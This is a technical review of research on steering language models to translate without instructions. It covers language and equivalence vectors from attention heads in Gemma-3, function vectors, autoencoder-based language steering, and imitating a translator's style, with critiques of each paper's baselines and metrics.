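Testing the first token identified the same top two language heads as the KL rule (head 0 in layer 24 and head 7 in layer 17). This makes sense because the first word of an answer usually reveals its language, unless it is a name or a punctuation mark. The top translation heads were also much the same, which Lasnier and colleagues found surprising. The first token was almost useless for finding translation heads in the invented example above, but real sentences often begin with something more specific than "Le", and averaging over many prompts can make an effect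 detectable even when it is weak in each one.

The other two choices also led to similar top heads. A token in the middle of the sentence depends on mostly the same heads as the first token, so the model apparently keeps using them after it starts its answer.

Lasnier and colleagues took the top 5% of each kind of head under each of the four rules, steered four Gemma-3 models with them, and compared the BLEU scores for English–French. All the rules led to about the same score with Gemma-3-12B, but the scores differed more as the models got smaller. The first token tended to work well for the mid-sized models, while the smaller ones did better with later or random positions. The KL rule was competitive at every size without being tuned for any of them, which is the main argument for using it. For a 12-billion-parameter model, a researcher could simply test the first token.

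Although so many positions lead to the same heads, the search may still miss some that sentence translation depends on. The sentence to be translated is the same in the clean and corrupted prompts, so a head that reads it and tracks which words still need translating may do almost the same thing in both runs. Inserting that head's clean output would then have little effect at any token position, even if the head is essential. This may be why the search did not find the heads that other researchers identified as matching output tokens to source tokens in a Qwen3 model. The method finds heads that pass on information about the task from the examples, which are the heads a steering vector needs if it is to replace a request.

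## Translating without an instruction by adding vectors

Lasnier and colleagues use the search to rank language heads and translation heads separately for each direction. They then take the top heads' outputs from a run whose prompt includes examples and add them to a run without examples.

The researchers build one vector for each head. For a direction such as English–French, they average the head's raw output over few-shot prompts, then multiply the average by the head's slice of the output projection. Vectors from language heads are called language vectors, and those from translation heads are called equivalence vectors, because the output must mean the same as the source.

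The model then receives the instruction-free prompt. The researchers multiply each vector by the amplification factor α and add it to the stream at the layer where its head sits. If h̄ᵢ is the average raw output of head i and Wᵢ is that head's slice of the output projection, the stream at one layer changes as follows:

x → x + α Σ h̄ᵢWᵢ, over the selected heads i in that layer

They do this for every token the model generates, with the same vectors each time.

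As an invented example, suppose a head produces two numbers and the stream holds three. The head's average output on English–French prompts is (0.5, 1), and the two rows of its slice are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, −1). Its vector is then

0.5 × (1, 0, 2) + 1 × (0, 1, −1) = (0.5, 1, 0)

With α = 2, a stream of (3, −1, 2) becomes (4, 1, 2) at that layer. If another selected head is five layers higher, its vector is added to the stream there, after the layers in between have processed the changed stream.

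Steering adds a vector to a head's normal output, whereas activation patching replaces that output. With α = 1, the residual stream therefore receives the head's output for the bare prompt plus its average output after several example translations.

### Separate layers or a single sum

Todd and colleagues added the sum of several heads' outputs at one layer, so some of those outputs entered the residual stream earlier than the model would normally have computed them. *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026), a later study of word translation, also defines its vector as a sum of head outputs. Wang and colleagues instead divided their refined vector equally among twelve heads, so no head's location received that head's own output.

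Lasnier and colleagues add each vector where the model normally writes it. The steered run therefore imitates more closely what the heads do with examples in the prompt, and a success is stronger evidence about those heads. The imitation isn't exact, because adding a vector in an early layer might cause a selected head in a later layer to produce part of its usual output on its own, and the average for that head is then added to it. This effect is probably small, because the later head has no example translations in the prompt to copy from.

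It is hard to tell how much the placement itself improves the translations, because Wang and colleagues also used an older model, different prompts and a different method of choosing heads from those behind the newer results.

Translating a sentence also requires adding the vectors over more tokens than translating a word does. When Todd and colleagues had GPT-J continue ordinary English text, they added the function vector at the last token of the prompt and at each token that followed. Lasnier and colleagues do the same for whole translations. The vectors are the same at every token, so they can't indicate which words the model has already translated. The model has to infer that from the source sentence and its own output so far, as it would in a prompted translation.

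### Scores on Gemma-3-12B

The main experiment steers about 2% of the model's heads, half of them language heads and half translation heads. In Gemma-3-12B, that is about 8 of each kind, or 10 of each if the researchers' code used the mistaken total of 1,024 heads. The abstract describes this as modifying "just 1% of the relevant heads", which sounds like fewer.

With these vectors and no instruction, Gemma-3-12B translated as well as or better than it did with the instructed prompt. It averaged 34.9 BLEU and 4.7 MetricX-24 when translating out of English, compared with 37.51 BLEU and 4.06 MetricX-24 for a prompt with five examples. Lasnier and colleagues take this small gap as a sign of how much the vectors convey.

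The two sets of scores are not directly comparable, because the steered scores are averages over the ten directions out of English, while the scores with five examples are averages over all twenty directions. According to the paper, translating into English is easier than translating out of it, so the ten directions into English probably raise the average with five examples.

The true gap is therefore probably smaller than 2.6 BLEU. It would disappear if the five-example prompt scored 34.9 out of English and 40.1 into English, which average 37.5. For MetricX-24, the corresponding scores would be 4.7 out of English and 3.4 into English. It is unclear whether the real differences between directions are that large. With five examples, Wang and colleagues' Llama 2 model scored almost 12 BLEU higher from German into English than from English into German, but almost 10 lower from Chinese into English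 than from English into Chinese. BLEU depends on how the target language splits into tokens as well as on translation quality.

Besides BLEU and MetricX-24, the researchers scored the steered translations with chrF++, which counts shared runs of characters and words; XCOMET, a learned score on which higher is better; and a version of MetricX-24 that works without a reference translation. They measured target-language accuracy for ablation but did not include it among the steering metrics. This would be a serious gap if they had relied on learned scores alone, but the BLEU score of 34.9 means that wrong-language outputs can't have been very common. If one output in ten had been in the wrong language and scored close to zero, the rest would have needed roughly 39 BLEU to bring the total to 34.9.

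### The choice of baseline

Prompting a base model with an instruction is a fairly weak baseline, because a request for a French translation helps only to the extent that similar requests preceded French translations in the training data. The prompt also contains no example translation.

The vectors come from prompts that contain example translations. If the researchers averaged over all 166 five-example prompts from their search, each vector draws on 830 examples. The averages may also include information that an instruction leaves out, such as how long an answer should be and where it should stop. A model that translates well but then keeps writing gets a lower BLEU score, so a vector could beat an instruction partly by improving the format of the output.

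The wording of the instruction also affects the result. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, one phrasing of the request made Llama 2 answer in the wrong language almost every time. A better instruction for Gemma-3-12B might raise the baseline, just as a better amplification factor might raise the steered score.

Even so, the instructed prompt is the right baseline for testing whether vectors can replace an instruction. With the vectors, a user gets translations that score about as well as if they had typed the instruction. The five-example prompt is a better baseline for measuring how much of the information in the examples remains after averaging. For Gemma-3-12B, most of it remains, and possibly nearly all, depending on how the twenty directions divide.

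### Smaller models

The steered translations got closer to the baseline, or further ahead of it, for reasons that varied with model size. The table shows the outcome for four Gemma-3 models alongside their scores with five examples. Those scores are averages over all twenty directions and roughly indicate how well each model can translate.

| Model | BLEU, five examples | MetricX-24, five examples | Steering compared with the instructed prompt |
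|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.5 | 4.1 | Equal or better with 1% of each kind of head |
| Gemma-3-4B | 33.2 | 4.8 | Competitive, particularly into English |
| Gemma-3-1B | 24.6 | 7.3 | Competitive, particularly into English |
| Gemma-3-270M | 12.2 | 13.6 | Much better on all five metrics |

Steering outperforms the instruction by the largest margin on Gemma-3-270M, the worst translator. Lasnier and colleagues explain that this model is too small to follow instructions reliably, so its baseline is very poor. Even with five examples, it gets an XCOMET score of only 0.39, compared with 0.84 for the 12-billion-parameter model. Steering improves its translations somewhat, but they are still bad.

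Adding the vectors brings out more of Gemma-3-270M's ability to translate than the instruction does. The vectors bypass the step of turning an instruction's words into an internal representation of the task, which may be where the small model fails.

This improvement is not good evidence that the model splits translation into language and meaning. As the previous section described, the model's top language head and top translation head have nearly the same average output. A vector that represented the examples' whole task, without separating language from meaning, could have produced the same improvement.

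For the models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, steering worked best when English was the target language. Lasnier and colleagues say this is because translation into English is generally easier. Another likely reason is that these models tend to write English anyway, so the language vectors need to change little and any weakness in them does less harm.

The researchers also steered the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models. Even models of similar size differ considerably in how well they translate when given five examples. Qwen3-4B averages 28.2 BLEU over the twenty directions, five points below Gemma-3-4B, and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 averages 26.7. Vectors built from a model's own activations can only use the languages that model has learned, so a modest score after steering may be close to the best the model could do.

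### Adding only one kind of vector

If translation needs both a target language and a requirement to keep the meaning, supplying only one should produce a recognisable failure. Gemma-3-12B scored low on translation out of English when the researchers steered only language heads or only translation heads. They also published five English–French examples, with the outputs from steering 1% of each kind of head alone.

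| Subject of the English sentence | Equivalence vectors only | Language vectors only |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's naval blockade of Germany | Accurate French | "Vrai" ("True") |
| A promise to cut carbon dioxide emissions | Accurate Chinese | Accurate French |
| Cuts that depend on China's economic output | Accurate Chinese | Accurate French |
| India's measures against an outbreak | Accurate Spanish, apart from a slip | Accurate French, apart from the same slip |
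| Simon's work before *The Simpsons* | French with a wrong word | "Vrai" |

The slip in the sentence about India is that both the Spanish and French outputs turn "pig catchers" into pig hunters. The last sentence says that Simon had worked on several shows in various positions. The French output translates "positions" as "positions", while the reference uses "postes", the usual word for jobs.

With only the equivalence vectors, all five outputs keep the meaning of the source, but just two are in French. All five are in French when only the language vectors are added, but two of them are just the word "Vrai". This is what you would expect if the equivalence vectors mainly carried the requirement to preserve meaning and the language vectors mainly carried the requirement to use the target language.

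Lasnier and colleagues write that the model often fails to translate when steered only with language heads, yet three of the five example outputs in that column are sound French translations. For each of the five sentences, one kind of vector alone was enough to get a French translation, though not always the same kind. The researchers chose these sentences to illustrate failures, so the proportions can't serve as failure rates. But the examples do show that the model sometimes meets a requirement without the vector for it.

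The frame of the prompt makes this understandable. If the language vectors ensure that French text follows an English statement, the few sensible continuations include a translation and a verdict on whether the statement is true. Both sentences that received "Vrai" are short factual claims like those in a quiz. With the equivalence vectors alone, something else must determine the output language. Both sentences that the model translated into Chinese are connected with China (the promise about emissions comes from a speaker named Hu), so the subject may have influenced the choice of language. The Spanish answer about India does not fit this pattern, and five sentences are too few to establish one.

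The equivalence vectors for this test may also contain some information about French, since they presumably come from prompts whose answers were all in French. The language vectors may contain some information about how the answers relate to their sources, because the two groups of heads overlap somewhat. The next section covers swapping vectors between translation directions, which tests for this mixing more directly.

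### How strongly to add the vectors

Lasnier and colleagues tried different amplification factors on Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3-4B and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. A factor of 1 adds each head's average output at its natural strength. For English–French, the best factors were between about 0.5 and 3.

The fewer heads they steered, the higher the factor had to be. This makes sense if several heads write similar information and their contributions add up, because a few heads at greater strength can then supply roughly as much of that information as many heads at lower strength.

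Too large a factor α eventually broke the model. A likely reason is that transformers rescale the stream before each block processes it, so a very large component shrinks the others. Suppose the stream has a length of 10, and the added vector has a length of 2 when α is 1 and points in an unrelated direction. After rescaling, the original content, which includes the sentence to be translated, keeps about 98% of its strength. If α is 10, the added vector has a length of 20, and the original content keeps only about 45%.

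Negative factors, which subtract the vectors, were extremely disruptive, but this result is hard to interpret from BLEU alone. The prompt contains no instruction to translate, so the unsteered model's score should already be low, and a model that answers in fluent English can score about as badly as one that writes nonsense.

In contrast to this tolerance for different strengths, Brumley and colleagues' model became incoherent when they changed a function vector's strength or added it at more than two layers. This may be partly because they added the complete sum at each layer, which multiplied the total amount added. Lasnier and colleagues also use many layers, but they add each head's contribution only once per token. This explanation is a guess, since the models and tasks also differed.

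### How many examples the vectors need

The researchers built English–French vectors for Gemma-3-12B from prompts with 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 50 examples to see whether using more than the usual five would help. Each time, they steered 1% of each kind of head and compared the result with ordinary prompting using the same number of examples.

The steered BLEU scores followed the same pattern as the prompted ones, except for a small drop when there were many examples. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the vectors reach a ceiling because the same number of vectors has to compress the information from more and more examples.

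A ceiling could also come from averaging across prompts rather than from a lack of space in the vectors. A longer prompt can help a model with particular words or phrases that happen to appear in its examples. Those words and phrases differ from prompt to prompt, so averaging removes most of them, however many numbers the vectors contain.

The number of prompts may also matter. Grouping the development sentences as in the search for heads gives 498 prompts with one example, 166 with five, 47 with twenty and 19 with fifty. If the researchers built the vectors from such groups, the vectors for fifty examples are averages over very few prompts and so are noisier. Repeating the test with an equal number of prompts for each length would show whether this difference causes the drop.

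### The conditions of the tests

All of these results come from base models, although the plain-language summary on the conference page introduces the work with systems like ChatGPT, which have had extensive further training. The vectors might work just as well in chat models, but these experiments didn't test that. Chat models follow requests to translate much more reliably than base models do, so an instructed prompt would be harder to match. They also use a different prompt format, and the further training may have changed what the heads output.

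The sentences used to compute the vectors are separate from the test sentences but come from the same collection. Both sets are single, well-edited sentences with professional-style translations, so a vector averaged over hundreds of them could encode their length and register as well as the request to translate. That would help with similar sentences but might not help with a chat message or a paragraph of a novel.

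The steered prompt contains no instruction, but it keeps the letters Q and A, which mark the end of the source sentence and show that a response should follow. The vectors were extracted from few-shot prompts in the same format. Without the letters, a base model might continue the English text, and the vectors would have to overcome that as well.

Todd and colleagues tested how much such a match matters for function vectors. They put single words into 20 other prompt formats and added vectors extracted with the original format. With these vectors and no examples, GPT-J answered 40.0% of queries correctly over their six main tasks, compared with 57.5% in the original format, though results varied widely between formats. Without a vector, it answered only 6.2% correctly in the other formats, so the vectors kept much of their effect. Vectors for whole sentences might lose less of their effect,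 because they are added again at every token, or more, because a sentence offers more chances for error.

Finally, all five metrics for the steered translations are automatic. They show that Gemma-3-12B translates when steered, since a model that did not translate could hardly reach 34.9 BLEU, but they are less suited to showing that steered and instructed translations are equally good. Two systems with the same average can make different mistakes, and translating a word as "positions" instead of "postes" changes a BLEU score very little, although a French reader would notice it at once. A blind comparison by professional translators would be a better test of whether the two are equally good.

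## What the language vector and the meaning vector carry

To see whether equivalence vectors depend on the direction they come from, Lasnier and colleagues combined vectors from different translation directions.

### Swapping vectors between directions

They steered Gemma-3-12B with 1% of each kind of head, as in the main experiment. To translate into Japanese, for instance, they took the language vectors from English–Japanese prompts and the equivalence vectors from each of the twenty directions in turn. They did the same for the other nineteen directions. They scored each output against a reference translation in the language vectors' target language.

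The scores stayed about the same whichever translation direction supplied the equivalence vectors, so an equivalence vector built from French answers works about as well for Japanese as one built from Japanese answers. If the French-built vector had pulled the output strongly towards French, BLEU against a Japanese reference would have fallen sharply.

Wolof was an exception. This presumably includes equivalence vectors taken from Wolof prompts working less well in other directions, since poor translations into Wolof could be equally poor with every equivalence vector and so would not break the pattern on their own. Lasnier and colleagues attribute the exception to language models' difficulty in writing languages like Wolof, which gives them worse representations of the directions involved.

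The swap shows that the language vectors determine the output language when both kinds of vector are present. The equivalence vectors could still push the output weakly towards French, because a stronger push towards Japanese would override it. A researcher could measure this weaker push by adding equivalence vectors alone and counting how often the output is in the language they came from. This happened in two of the five English–French examples described above, so any push towards French is easy to override.

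### How similar the vectors are

Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point the same way, regardless of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Lasnier and colleagues computed it between the average outputs of the single top head of each kind in Gemma-3-12B, for every pair of translation directions. Transformer activations often share a large component whatever the text, which can make any two averages look alike, so the researchers also averaged the same heads' outputs over 1,000 samples of ordinary educational web text as a baseline.

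The equivalence vectors had cosines of roughly 0.7 to 0.9 with each other and close to 0 with the baseline. Every translation direction had English as its source or target, and the cosines were around 0.9 when two directions had English on the same side. The top translation head's output therefore seems to differ a little depending on whether English is the source or the target.

Vectors with a cosine of 0.9 between them can still carry information about a particular language. Suppose each vector is the sum of a part of length 3 that all translation directions share and a part of length 1 that is specific to one translation direction, and that all these parts are at right angles to each other. The cosine between two such vectors is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9, although the specific part is a third as long as the shared one. At a cosine of 0.7, it would be about two thirds as long.

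The language vectors were most similar when they shared a target language. Otherwise, their similarity mostly fell to the baseline. The exceptions were Japanese with Chinese, Portuguese with Spanish, and Spanish with French, which are related languages or share part of a script. English is the only target that occurs more than once among the twenty directions, so all the evidence that matching targets have similar vectors comes from translation into English. Comparing English–French with Spanish–French would show whether a vector for French depends on the source language.

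Directions with Wolof had the lowest similarities for both kinds of vector, about 0.3 below the rest.

A high cosine does not guarantee that one vector can replace another. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this on twelve short tasks, including English–Spanish word translation, in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Nadaf extracted vectors using one wording of the prompt and added them when the model was given another wording. After accounting for the task, the cosine between the vectors for the two wordings explained at most 1.1 more percentage points of the variation in accuracy. The experiment varied the wording rather than the language and used vectors from the whole residual stream, so it doesn't contradict the results for translation heads. But it is a reason to give more weight to the swap, where the researchers measured the translations themselves.

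### What the vectors decode to

Researchers can convert a steering vector into token scores, as a model does with its final residual stream, and see which tokens score highest. Lasnier and colleagues listed the top 20 tokens for the leading head of each kind in four Gemma-3 models, for five translation directions from English. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Target | Language vector | Equivalence vector |
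|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | French | "verticalLayout", "Benutzer", "Herz" | Nearly the same list |
| 1B | French | "à", "que", "mais", "très" | Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and English words |
| 4B | French | "French", "Quebec", "pour", "à" | "Pérez", "Pokémon", Cyrillic letters |
| 4B | Swahili | "Tanzania", "African", "Kenyans" | "impactful", Korean and Cyrillic fragments |
| 12B | Portuguese | "pessoas", "também", "você" | "Vegetation", "Planting", Greek, Chinese and Korean |
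| 12B | Swahili | Mostly Indonesian or Malay, Japanese and Polish | "Plants", "Workforce", Thai and Japanese |

In models with at least 1 billion parameters, most of the language vectors decode to words in the target language or words about the places where people speak it. Lasnier and colleagues write that this pattern holds across model sizes and directions, but Swahili fits it poorly. The 4-billion-parameter model's list is mostly English words and African place names, and the 12-billion-parameter model's list has only one clearly Swahili word, "kuwa" ("to be"). The 1-billion-parameter model's list is mostly Swahili, yet that model translates less well overall, so having more target-language words in the list is evidently not a sign of how well a model can use a language.

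A vector from English–Portuguese prompts is unlikely to decode to a list of common Portuguese words by chance, so a coherent list like this is evidence of what the vector carries. An incoherent list is much weaker evidence, because a vector can affect what later layers compute without pointing towards any output token.

The mixture of scripts in the equivalence vectors is therefore hard to interpret. It is consistent with the vectors representing a requirement independent of language, but Gemma's vocabulary covers many languages, so a vector unrelated to any output token should also decode to a mixture. Both vectors do this in the 270-million-parameter model, where the lists are noise. "Planting" appears in all five lists for the 12-billion-parameter model's equivalence vectors, which confirms that these vectors resemble each other but is little evidence of what they do.

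Todd and colleagues' English–French function vector made GPT-J translate 44.7% of the test words, although it decodes to fragments. They then built a new vector whose decoding matched the original's 100 most probable tokens, and it reached 4.8%. A vector matched to all 50,000 tokens reached 42.0%. Most of the vector's effect therefore depends on information missing from its top 100 tokens. Nadaf also found that, in newer models, vectors with over 90% accuracy on tasks such as English–Spanish decoded to incoherent tokens.

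The decoding method also affects which language a researcher finds. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied several methods to the same hidden states. Direct decoding favoured English, while a method based on each state's position relative to the model's states for texts in each language gave more weight to the task's languages. They did not study steering vectors, but this bias towards English might help explain the English words in the 4-billion-parameter model's Swahili vector.

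Patching offers evidence that doesn't depend on decoding. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) used sentences that Gemma-3-4B translates well in one direction and badly in another. They copied the residual stream at the prompt's last token from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. When the good run was a translation into English, copying at layer 16 usually switched the output to English, and copying from a run on a different sentence worked just as well. Using the same sentence helped only from layer 17 onward. The choice of a specific non-English language took effect at about layer 24.

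This supports a separation between the target language and the content of a particular sentence. An equivalence vector differs from that content, because averaging over many sentences removes most of their content and leaves the requirement to preserve it. The two strongest language heads that Lasnier and colleagues found for English–French in this model are in layers 24 and 17. Layer 24 fits the late choice of language well, but layer 17 is where content first had an effect.

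### One vector and ten languages

In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk and colleagues asked whether a vector from one translation direction also helps with other target languages. They built function vectors from English–French, English–German and English–Spanish word pairs, using Todd and colleagues' method. The models, each with 2 to 3 billion parameters, were Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Cohere's multilingual Tiny Aya.

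The test set had 120 English words with translations into those three languages and into Italian, Portuguese, Russian, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Hindi. The researchers gave the model a prompt without examples, added one of the vectors, and recorded how far the first token of each correct translation moved up the model's ranking of possible next tokens:

gain = rank without the vector − rank with the vector

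On average, the correct translations rose in the ranking in all ten languages, mainly when the researchers added the vector in the middle layers. The gains were largest for Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Japanese and Chinese, whose words started much lower and had more room to rise.

However, a model that always picks its most probable token translates a word correctly only if the right token ranks first. Laiyk and colleagues point out that a token can rise from rank 10,000 to 5,000 and still be far from the top. The average gain also depends heavily on words that start very low. Among 120 words, one that rises from rank 50,000 to 10,000 adds 333 places to the average. If 60 words rise from second to first, the average increases by only half a place, although the model now translates 60 more words.

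The tokens whose probability increased most suggest that the vector favors words related in meaning to the source word. Making all foreign words more likely could also improve these ranks, but it would not explain this pattern. For "password", these tokens included the Italian "parola", the Spanish "contraseña" and the Russian "пароль" in Gemma-2-2B. For "deadline", they included the Italian "scadenza", the Spanish "plazo" and the Portuguese "prazo" in Tiny Aya.

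Not all the promoted tokens were translations. Gemma-2-2B's list for "spoon" starts with "spoon" itself, ahead of the Russian, Portuguese and Spanish words, and Tiny Aya's list for "spinach" includes "kale" and "greens". The vectors seem to favour words close in meaning to the source, in any language, including English. (*Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that function vectors transfer between languages, for a task other than translation.)

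The vectors may transfer partly because they come from mostly the same heads. Laiyk and colleagues ranked the heads separately for several translation directions from English and compared the top ten for each. Eight of the ten heads were the same for every direction in Gemma-2-2B, seven in Llama-3.2-3B and six in Tiny Aya.

They also tested what happens without the vector's direction in the residual stream. If u is the function vector scaled to length 1, the projection changes each activation h at one layer to

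h → h − α(h · u)u

With α = 1, this removes only the component of h along u. The correct translations then fell in rank, again in languages other than the one the vector came from and mostly when the change was in the middle layers. The model could apparently use this direction for translation even without an added vector.

Accuracy barely changed on eleven general benchmarks, including school science questions and multiple-choice exams in German, Spanish and French. The paper reports a largest change of one or two points, but its results include a three-point drop for Gemma-2-2B on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. The other 32 comparisons are within two points.

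Laiyk and colleagues conclude that the projection mainly affects translation. But they measured translation by rank and the benchmarks by accuracy, and rank is more sensitive. A correct translation can fall hundreds of places in rank without changing the model's output, whereas benchmark accuracy changes only when the model selects a different answer. Measuring translation accuracy before and after the projection would make the comparison fairer.

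### Whether the two studies agree

Differences in how the researchers corrupted their prompts may explain why one function vector works for ten languages even though each language vector is specific to one. Laiyk and colleagues shuffled the translations within one language, which is close to the translation corruption of Lasnier and colleagues.

Both corruptions leave the target language visible, so neither search favours heads that carry only the language. The resulting function vector should resemble an equivalence vector and carry little information about the target language. This is an inference from the two methods, and neither study tested it directly. If it is right, the studies agree, and Laiyk and colleagues' vectors make correct words more likely in many languages for the same reason that equivalence vectors alone can produce an accurate Chinese sentence when the target is French.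 A search that mixed the languages of the answers might have produced a much more language-specific vector.

The inference has a weakness, because shuffling affects only the choice of heads. The average outputs come from intact prompts with French answers, so a head chosen for its role in preserving meaning can still add information about French to the vector. Todd and colleagues shuffled answers in the same way, and their vector produced French. GPT-J completed "The word 'daily' means" with "tous les jours" when steered with the vector and with "every day" without it. However, they chose heads by their average effect over many tasks, so they may have included heads that a search on translation alone would have missed.

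Wang and colleagues also built their vectors with shuffled translations. These vectors reduced wrong-language answers, but the prompts already named the target language, so the vectors may only have made Llama 2 more responsive to that name.

The examples from Laiyk and colleagues give mixed evidence on whether the vectors favor the target language. For "password", Llama-3.2-3B's probability of the Spanish word rose by 0.214, while no other listed translation gained more than about 0.005, which looks like a preference for one language. In Gemma-2-2B, the largest gain for the same word was for the Italian "parola", even though none of the three vectors came from Italian prompts. One could measure how much of the target language remains by extracting one vector with each kind of corruption from the same word pairs, then counting the languages of the top-ranked answers.

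## How steering compares with prompting

Lasnier and colleagues found that steered translations scored about as well as instructed ones, but this doesn't show whether the vectors affect the model internally in the same way as an instruction. Other researchers have compared steering with prompting for controlling output language, style and format, and a few have also compared their effects on activations.

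### Steering the output language

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks an activation down into a few directions, called features, chosen from many thousands. Researchers train it to rebuild the activation from those few features, and many features correspond to something recognisable, such as text in one language.

Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, used such features to steer three base models. To find a feature for German, they ran 1,000 sentences through the model in German and five other languages and looked for features that were much more active on the German versions:

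score = average over sentences of (activation on the German version − mean activation on the other five versions)

They then added the feature's direction to the residual stream at one layer, with the score as the amplification factor.

Such a feature comes from plain sentences, without any request or examples, so there is no reason to expect it to encode the request to translate. Zwirner and colleagues therefore still asked the model to translate an English sentence "into a target language" and left out only the language's name. They compared this setup with an ordinary prompt that named the language. The table shows averages over German, Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese, with 100 sentences each.

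| Model | Right language, prompt | Right language, feature | BLEU, prompt | BLEU, feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 98% | 96% | 30.9 | 9.1 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 97% | 91% | 34.8 | 11.7 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 95% | 91% | 30.7 | 14.8 |

The features selected the language almost as reliably as the prompt did. An earlier method, which steers individual network units associated with a language, did much worse, getting the language right in 5%, 25% and 45% of cases on the same three models. The comparison slightly favors the features because Zwirner and colleagues tried several for each language and reported the one that performed best on the task.

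BLEU was far lower with steering, mainly because the steered models kept writing after the translation. Some invented another English sentence, and others repeated digits. Zwirner and colleagues scored the first 128 tokens of each output. If a translation takes 40 of those tokens and nothing after it matches the reference, each n-gram precision in the BLEU formula falls to about a third of what it would otherwise be, and so does the score. The extra text could therefore account for the whole gap.

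The translations themselves also contain errors. One German output begins "Auf Montag, Wissenschaftler", where it should begin "Am Montag" followed by the verb. A Chinese output leaves out the crash when translating a sentence about a plane that crashed and exploded. Scoring each output only up to the end of the translation would show how much of the loss comes from such errors.

Vectors from few-shot prompts may avoid the extra text because they can also carry information about where an answer should stop. A feature for German has no obvious connection to an answer's length.

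Features from later layers generally worked best, which fits Qian and Scherrer's finding that the choice of a specific non-English language takes effect in the later layers. Chinese in Llama 3.1 was an exception, where earlier layers worked best. Halving the steering strength sharply reduced both language accuracy and BLEU. Increasing it by half improved language accuracy and raised BLEU slightly.

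### Using a vector and a prompt together

Zwirner and colleagues tested combining steering with prompting on question answering rather than translation. Llama 3.1 received a passage and a question in English and had to answer in another language. They specified that language with a note in the prompt, by steering with the feature, or with both. GPT-4 judged whether the answers were correct.

| Language | Right language: feature | Right language: prompt | Right language: both | Correct: feature | Correct: prompt | Correct: both |
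|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 38% | 36% | 84% | 27% | 27% | 60% |
| Spanish | 80% | 29% | 95% | 44% | 18% | 64% |
| Chinese | 82% | 20% | 96% | 46% | 13% | 55% |

Combining the prompt and the feature was clearly the most reliable method. It also succeeded more often than it would have if each had a separate chance of switching the language. For German, the prompt alone failed in 64% of cases and the feature alone in 62%, so two independent attempts would both fail in about 40% of cases and at least one would succeed in 60%. The combination succeeded in 84%. A simple explanation is that both push the model towards German, and in many cases only the two together are enough. Zwirner and colleagues similarly suggest that the feature strengthens the model's response to the prompt instead of starting the switch on its own.

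Among answers in the right language, accuracy was 4 to 7 percentage points lower with the feature than with the prompt. This is only weak evidence that the feature reduces accuracy, because the questions answered in the right language differed between the two conditions, and the prompt alone produced only 20 answers in Chinese.

Prompting was a weak baseline in this test because the model was the base version of Llama 3.1 and the request was a short note in English at the end of a long English prompt. A chat model would probably follow such a request much more often, leaving less for steering to add.

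Zwirner, Hu and colleagues conclude that combining steering with prompting controls the output language more reliably than either method alone. Their paper, *Improving SAE-based Language Steering with Prompting in Large Language Models*, was written for a Japanese language-processing meeting in March 2026 and was not peer reviewed. It presents the same results for Llama 3.1, so it is not an independent replication. It also doesn't test the combination on translation. The closest evidence for translation comes from Wang and colleagues, whose vectors reduced wrong-language answers to prompts that already named the language.

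### Imitating a translator's style

A user may want a translation to have a property that is hard to describe in an instruction, such as the style of a particular literary translator. In *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization*, Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used seven novels in seven languages, each with two professional English translations. They asked chat versions of the three models above to translate paragraphs from each novel in the style of one of its translators.

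To measure style, they trained a classifier for each novel and model to distinguish the two translators' work from the model's own translations. The classifiers were right 86% of the time on average. The style score is the average probability that the classifier assigns to the intended translator.

They tried three kinds of prompt. One only asked for a translation, one added a written description of the style, and one included 20 examples of the translator's work. They also compared three kinds of steering:

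- An average-difference vector came from activations on the translator's versions minus activations on the model's own versions.
- A trained edit changed the activations in a way that the researchers fitted to the 20 examples.
- A sparse autoencoder supplied 40 features that best separated the translator's versions from the model's, and the researchers moved each one towards its usual value for the translator.

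| Method | Style score, Gemma 2 (2B) | Style score, Gemma 2 (9B) | Style score, Llama 3.1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Description of the style | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 20 examples in the prompt | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Average-difference vector | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Trained edit | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Autoencoder features | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

Scalena and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the autoencoder method outperforms prompting and the other kinds of steering. It scored 0.03 and 0.02 higher than prompting with 20 examples on the Gemma models, but 0.01 lower on Llama, where they used an autoencoder for only one layer, which may not have been the best one. The trained edit scored higher than the autoencoder method on both larger models. Translation quality was about the same throughout, with COMET scores between 0.67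 and 0.73.

Steering had a clearer advantage in speed, because the model doesn't have to process 20 examples each time. The larger Gemma model generated 25.1 tokens per second with the autoencoder features and 16.8 with the examples in its prompt.

The style score also has a serious weakness. When Scalena and colleagues steered very strongly, the classifiers rated the output in some languages as almost certainly human-written, although most of it was nonsense. A small increase in the score therefore does not prove that a reader would recognise the translator.

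They then compared the effects of steering and examples on the activations. They trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, on the activation at the last token of prompts with 20 examples. The examples were a human translator's work in half of the prompts and machine translations in the other half. The probe predicted with about 95% accuracy, before the model had written anything, whether the style classifier would label the translation human or machine.

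The researchers applied the same probe to activations from steered models, which were not in its training data. They considered texts that the style classifier had labelled as machine translation before steering. Where steering changed the label to human, the probe gave an average probability of human style of 0.94 for the smaller Gemma model and 0.93 for the larger one. Where steering did not change the label, the averages were 0.07 and 0.12.

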